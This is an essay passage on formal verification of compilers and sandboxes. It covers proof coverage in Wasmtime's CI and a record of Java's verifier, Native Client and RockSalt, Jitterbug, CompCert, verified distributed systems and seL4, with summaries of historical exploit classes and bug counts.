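In its April post, the Bytecode Alliance promised to speed up work on adding the verification to Wasmtime's own repository, so that continuous integration would check every change to a lowering rule. The plan predated the fault's discovery. In January, one of Arrival's developers, replying to a question from Jang (2026) in *The new rule verifier*, had said that they hoped to add it that spring. The project does not appear to have announced since then that the checks run on every change, so users shouldn't assume that they do. Anyone who needs to know can check whether the automatic tests on a recent change to a lowering rule include the verifier.

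Storing the verifier alongside the code does not by itself keep the proof up to date. Wasmtime's source tree has a folder for Crocus, and cfallin (2024) was already reviewing the code for it in September 2024, but the model still did not cover the changes in version 32.

Running time should not be a serious obstacle. According to the instructions for Arrival, reproduced by ecosyste.ms, a run with continuous-integration settings takes 10 to 60 minutes on an ordinary x86 machine. Agni already runs daily on development branches of the Linux kernel, although its solving times have sometimes grown to well over an hour.

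### When to fail the build

Suppose the developers of the example machine have a compiler with nine lowering rules, one for each instruction, and a proof for each rule. Somebody then adds a tenth rule, which turns PUSH n, LOAD into a direct read of cell n, but forgets to check that n is at most 63. All nine proofs still succeed. A build that only reruns existing proofs would pass, so it should also compare the list of proofs with the list of rules:

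```
rules in the compiler          10
proved                          9
exempt, with a written reason   0
neither                         1    PUSH n, LOAD    → the build fails
```

When Jang ran Arrival, it stopped at a rule for floating-point constants because one function had no specification. This was inconvenient because Jang wanted to check a different rule, but silently skipping the function would have been worse. A list of exemptions lets the rest of the run continue and shows an auditor what remains unproved. The build should also fail if the solver times out, because the rule is still unproved.

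A rule can also pass because its left side never matches anything, so Arrival reports separately whether each rule is applicable. To test the whole setup, developers can reintroduce an old fault, such as the wrong mask, and confirm that the build fails.

Each proof result should list the exact versions of the rules, specifications, processor model and solver. The build can store a hash of each file and reuse the result only if every hash still matches. With this check, the first rule change in version 32 would have shown that the proof no longer covered Cranelift.

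The same checks need to run on every release line that still gets security fixes. For example, version 43, already out by April, did not have the overflowing value number, but version 36, which the project supports for two years, had the fault until October. A proof about the newest code would not have covered version 36.

The operator of a host also has to record exactly which version of Wasmtime it runs, to know which proofs and audits apply. But staying on that version can be dangerous. ARM64 hosts that installed April's fixes and then stopped updating still had the branch-table fault in October, and users of version 24, whose support had ended in August, got no fix. If a proof takes weeks to update, users must either keep running the proved version with a known fault or switch to a repaired version that hasn't been proved yet. If the update takes an hour, the developers can finish it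 before they release the repair.

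## How verified machines and sandboxes have fared in use

Wasmtime's advisories cover a short period, but the record of checked and verified machines goes back to the 1990s. Most of that record predates 2025, so much of the software has since changed or gone out of use.

### Java's verifier and its trusted library

From 1995, web pages could include applets, small Java programs that ran in a sandbox inside the browser. A bytecode verifier checked each applet before it ran. Raymie Stata and Martín Abadi published a type system for part of Java's bytecode in 1998, and by 2003 Gerwin Klein and Tobias Nipkow had proved models of bytecode verifiers correct in Isabelle, though not the verifier that shipped with Java.

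The sandbox still failed repeatedly. In 2016, Holzinger, Triller and colleagues, in *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation*, examined 87 public exploits, which are programs that use a fault to carry out an attack. After they removed duplicates and exploits that didn't work, 61 remained. Of these, 56 bypassed the sandbox completely, three revealed information and two stopped the machine from working properly. An exploit often combined several weaknesses:

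| Weakness | Exploits that used it, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Using classes that are off limits to guests | 32 |
| Loading classes that the guest should not be able to load | 31 |
| Defining a new class with full permissions | 31 |
| Reaching private fields and methods through reflection, which lets a program inspect other code | 28 |
| Getting a trusted class to make a call on the guest's behalf | 22 |
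| Calling methods that check only their immediate caller | 22 |
| Misusing method handles, a newer alternative to reflection | 21 |
| Confusing types or restoring manipulated objects from stored data | 9 |
| Getting trusted code to run the guest's code with full permissions | 7 |

Nearly all of these weaknesses concern Java's library, which plays the same part as the host functions of a small virtual machine. The library's classes run with full permissions and decide what an applet may do. For most sensitive operations, they check every caller in the chain that led to the request. Some methods check only the last one, which makes this possible:

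```
guest → load a restricted class                      caller is the guest      refused
guest → library method → load a restricted class     caller is the library    allowed
```

The bytecode can be valid in both cases. Holzinger and colleagues estimate that changing three such methods would have stopped 22 of the 61 exploits.

The study has no separate count for verifier faults. The closest figure is for type confusion, in which the machine treats an object as though it had another type. A bytecode verifier should prevent this, but four of the 61 exploits relied on it. Library code can also cause type confusion, so the verifier may have been responsible for fewer than four. The verifier did have serious faults, however, including one from 2012 (CVE-2012-1723) that let programs access some fields without a proper type check.

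Java's maintainers often fixed the particular fault and left the underlying weakness. The number of restricted packages grew from four in the first release of Java 7 to 47 in a 2016 release of Java 8. With small changes, an exploit for a 2013 fault still worked on another Java 8 release. Oracle later gave up on this kind of sandbox, dropping browser applets from Java 11 in 2018 and permanently disabling the Security Manager, which enforced the permissions, in Java 24 in March 2025.

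### Native Client and RockSalt

Google's Native Client ran machine code from web pages inside Chrome and confined it with software fault isolation. A checker had to approve the code first. This is harder on x86 processors than on ARM64 because x86 instructions vary in length, so the same bytes can have two meanings:

```
bytes                           B8 CD 80 00 00
starting at the first byte      put the number 32,973 in a register
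starting at the second byte     call the operating system (on Linux)
```

If a guest could jump into the middle of an instruction, it could run an instruction that the checker never examined. Native Client therefore required code to clear the lowest five bits of any computed address just before jumping to it, so the jump could land only on a multiple of 32. The checker confirmed that an instruction started at every such position and that no other jump could skip the step that cleared the bits.

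In 2009, Google invited outsiders to attack its Native Client sandbox, and more than 600 people took part. The winning team reported 12 valid issues, some of them in the sandbox's first checker. According to Google's *Native Client Security Contest* (2009), none of the entries revealed a fundamental flaw in the design.

In *Verified Software-Based Fault Isolation*, Morrisett, Tan and colleagues report that they found Google's checker too hard to prove correct, so they wrote a new one, RockSalt, and proved it correct in Coq. RockSalt uses tables that they generated from a description of the permitted instructions. Their theorem, given in *RockSalt* (2012), is that if the checker accepts a program and the host loads it correctly, the program accesses only its own data and stays within its own code.

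The proof calls a state locally safe if the program's code and memory limits are unchanged and the next instruction starts where the checker expected one. Most instructions lead from one locally safe state directly to another. A computed jump takes two steps, because the program first clears the address bits and then jumps:

```
ordinary instruction or fixed jump     locally safe → locally safe
computed jump                          locally safe → bits cleared → locally safe
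```

By induction, the program never leaves its limits.

RockSalt's core had about 80 lines, compared with about 600 statements in Google's checker. RockSalt checked a large generated program in 0.24 seconds, while Google's checker took 0.90. The size comparison favors RockSalt because Google's code also identified the processor and handled floating-point instructions. RockSalt supported only 32-bit programs without floating point. The researchers translated the final checker from Coq into C by hand and did not prove the translation correct, but it gave the same results as Google's checker on more than 2,000 small programs.

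Work on the proof also uncovered an error in the processor model. The researchers had compared the model with a real processor on more than 10 million executed instructions, but these tests missed one wrong bit in the model's description of a rarely used form of the instruction that copies data. They found the mistake when they tried and failed to prove that no sequence of bytes could stand for two different instructions.

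Harvard SEAS's *NaCl to give way to RockSalt* (2012) reported that the researchers expected browsers might adopt RockSalt, but there appears to be no public record that Chrome did. Google was already working on its own replacement for Chrome's existing checker. In April 2012, pasko-google's *validator_ragel* added a table-driven checker to Chrome, though the old one remained the default. One of the reviewers was Mark Seaborn, the Google engineer whose idea for a table-driven checker RockSalt had also used. Chrome may therefore have gained much of RockSalt's simplicity without its proof.

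Google retired Native Client for other reasons. Nelson (2017), in *Goodbye PNaCl, Hello WebAssembly!*, explained that few people used the portable version and that WebAssembly worked in several browsers. Dunk (2023), in *PSA*, announced Native Client's removal for extensions outside ChromeOS, and ChromeOS (2025) set April 2026 as the end of support for the last managed devices. RockSalt probably never protected Chrome's users, so there is no record of how it performed under attack.

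### Jitterbug in the Linux kernel

Jitterbug changed software that many people use. Luke Nelson, Jacob Van Geffen, Emina Torlak and Xi Wang presented it in 2020 to verify the JIT compilers that translate eBPF bytecode inside Linux. These compilers mostly translate one bytecode instruction at a time, so the proof can also go one instruction at a time. Jitterbug runs the compiler on an instruction whose registers and constants are unknown and works out what the resulting machine code does. An SMT solver then looks for a case in which the bytecode and the machine code give different results, much as Crocus does for Cranelift's lowering rules.

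The researchers fixed a fault in how the 32-bit ARM compiler handled eBPF programs that shift a 64-bit number right by a constant. The compiler copied the constant into ARM's shift instructions, but ARM uses the bit pattern for 0 to mean a right shift by 32. A shift by 0, which should do nothing, therefore changed the number. A solver helps with such faults because it considers every constant, including 0, which a programmer might not think to test.

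With Jitterbug, the researchers found and fixed 16 previously unknown bugs in five existing compilers. They also wrote and verified a new compiler for 32-bit RISC-V processors and added optimisations to others. Linux's developers accepted all of this work into the kernel.

The existing compilers were written in C, so the researchers had to translate them by hand into a language that Jitterbug could analyse. Their results therefore depended on that translation and on the version of each compiler they had translated.

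Another serious fault, CVE-2021-29154, came to light in April 2021 and affected both of Linux's x86 compilers. These compilers make several passes over a program to find the shortest form of each jump. They could calculate a jump's distance from positions that belonged to different passes, so the jump could land in the wrong place and let an attacker run code in the kernel. Checking the translation of one instruction at a time would probably miss this, for the same reason that checking Cranelift's lowering rules would probably miss its faulty branch distances.

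### Six processor-years of testing CompCert

CompCert, the verified C compiler, makes 18 passes through 9 intermediate languages, according to Ahmed and colleagues. Its main theorem is that the compiled program behaves as the source program allows. In 2011, Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr used Csmith, which generates random C programs, to differentially test CompCert and several unverified compilers.

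Over three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. In CompCert, they found six faults that silently produced wrong code. All six were in the front end, which at the time had no proof. One affected this expression:

```
-1 <= (1 && x)
```

The right side is 0 or 1, so the comparison should always return 1 (true). CompCert treated both sides as unsigned numbers, which turned the −1 on the left into the largest 32-bit number, and returned 0.

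Two other bugs involved the verified part. CompCert generated a PowerPC instruction with a number too large for its 16-bit field, because the processor model did not include that limit. The assembler rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted. The researchers also found a handful of crashes.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports no wrong-code faults in CompCert's optimiser, although every other compiler tested had some there. By early 2011, the researchers had spent about six years of processor time on CompCert and could find no wrong-code faults anywhere in its development version. CompCert's main developer had meanwhile extended the proof to some of the previously faulty conversions between number types, and later versions also gained a verified parser.

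The Csmith results are unusually good evidence because the researchers ran the same test on verified and unverified compilers. CompCert is smaller than GCC and LLVM and optimises less, which probably explains some of the difference in the bug totals. Csmith's programs used no floating-point numbers, so the test could not reveal faults in how the compilers handle them.

### Sixteen bugs in verified distributed systems

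In 2017, Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang, Xi Wang and Arvind Krishnamurthy looked for bugs in three verified research systems: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In such systems, several computers cooperate to store data or agree on a sequence of requests. The researchers read the code and tested it, concentrating on the assumptions behind the proofs, and found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
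| Unproved code that connects the system to the network and disk | 11 | the program erased its old saved state before writing the new one, so a crash in between could lose data |
| Specification | 3 | IronFleet's did not require the system to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 2 | interrupting the checker could make it report an incorrect program as verified |

Some of these bugs could crash servers or give clients wrong results, even though the proofs were still valid. But the researchers found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. The protocols were the hardest part to get right and the main subject of the proofs. Reports on comparable unverified systems did include protocol bugs.

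The 16 bugs came from a small part of the trusted code, mostly at its interface with the verified code. The researchers then built a toolkit to test that interface, which could detect 13 of the 16.

### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a small operating system kernel that keeps programs apart. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof in Isabelle that its 8,700 lines of C follow their specification. The proof had about 200,000 lines and, including the tools that the researchers had to build, took about 20 person-years.

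Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had revealed 16 faults. The proof revealed another 144. None of the 144 came from a flawed algorithm, because the researchers had already checked the design in an earlier proof, which led to about 500 changes to the design documents, around half of them to fix errors. All of these faults lay in the part the proof was meant to cover, and the developers fixed them before the proof was finished.

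The 2009 proof relied on the C compiler, the kernel's assembly code, its start-up code and the processor all being correct. In 2013, Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein extended the proof to the compiled ARM code, so the compiler no longer had to be trusted. Later proofs showed that seL4 keeps programs' data separate but did not cover timing leaks. In 2014, other researchers measured these leaks on seL4 and found that the available defences worked less well on newer processors.

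seL4 has also faced deliberate attacks. In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, professional attackers received control of a Linux guest on an unmanned helicopter's mission computer. seL4 separated this guest from the rest of the system, and the attackers could neither break out nor disrupt the flight. This is stronger evidence than the mere absence of reported attacks, though it concerns one system and one team.

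### How far the counts can be trusted

Software that nobody attacks can look safer than it is, and no verified machine discussed here is known to have been attacked as heavily as Java. The security company Kaspersky counted 14.1 million attacks with Java exploits in the year to August 2013, according to eWeek's *Java Attacks Surge in 2013* (2013), and Fraunhofer IEM describes Java as cyber criminals' main route of attack in 2013 and 2014. By contrast, CompCert's users mostly compile their own code, and the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied were research prototypes.

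The number of reported faults also depends on who looks for them and how. A single research company supplied 52 of the 87 Java exploits, so the counts partly reflect that company's interests. Wasmtime's advisories rose sharply in April 2026 because developers had used language models to search for faults. Fonseca and colleagues focused their search on places where the proofs relied on assumptions, which raised the share of bugs they found there.

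Researchers also tend to choose small components with clear specifications to verify, so a low number of faults in such a component may be partly due to its size. Counts of faults found by a proof are less affected by this problem. The 144 faults in seL4 were real errors in existing code, and counting them requires no comparison with an unverified kernel. However, further testing and use would have revealed some of them, so the count does not show how many would have harmed anyone.

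### Whether verification only moves bugs elsewhere

There is some evidence for the objection that verification only moves bugs to the parts without proofs. All six wrong-code faults in CompCert were outside the proof, as were the causes of all 16 bugs in the distributed systems. SafeJIT's proof missed two faults because of its trusted model. A new mechanism for checking proofs can also add bugs, as BCF's certificate checker did.

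Verification did not generally cause the faults found outside the proofs. CompCert would have needed a front end, and the distributed systems would have needed code for disks and networks, with or without verification. Csmith's results for optimisers suggest that verified software has fewer bugs than comparable unverified software, because wrong-code faults appeared in every unverified compiler but not in CompCert. In seL4 and the eBPF compilers, the developers corrected faulty code, which removed those bugs rather than moving them elsewhere.

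When one part of a sandbox becomes hard to break, however, attackers can look for an easier one, so the benefit of a proof depends on what remains unproved. Even with Java's verifier in place, attackers could target a huge library that had full permissions. Fully proving the verifier correct would have stopped at most a few of the 61 exploits, while changing the three library methods would have stopped 22.
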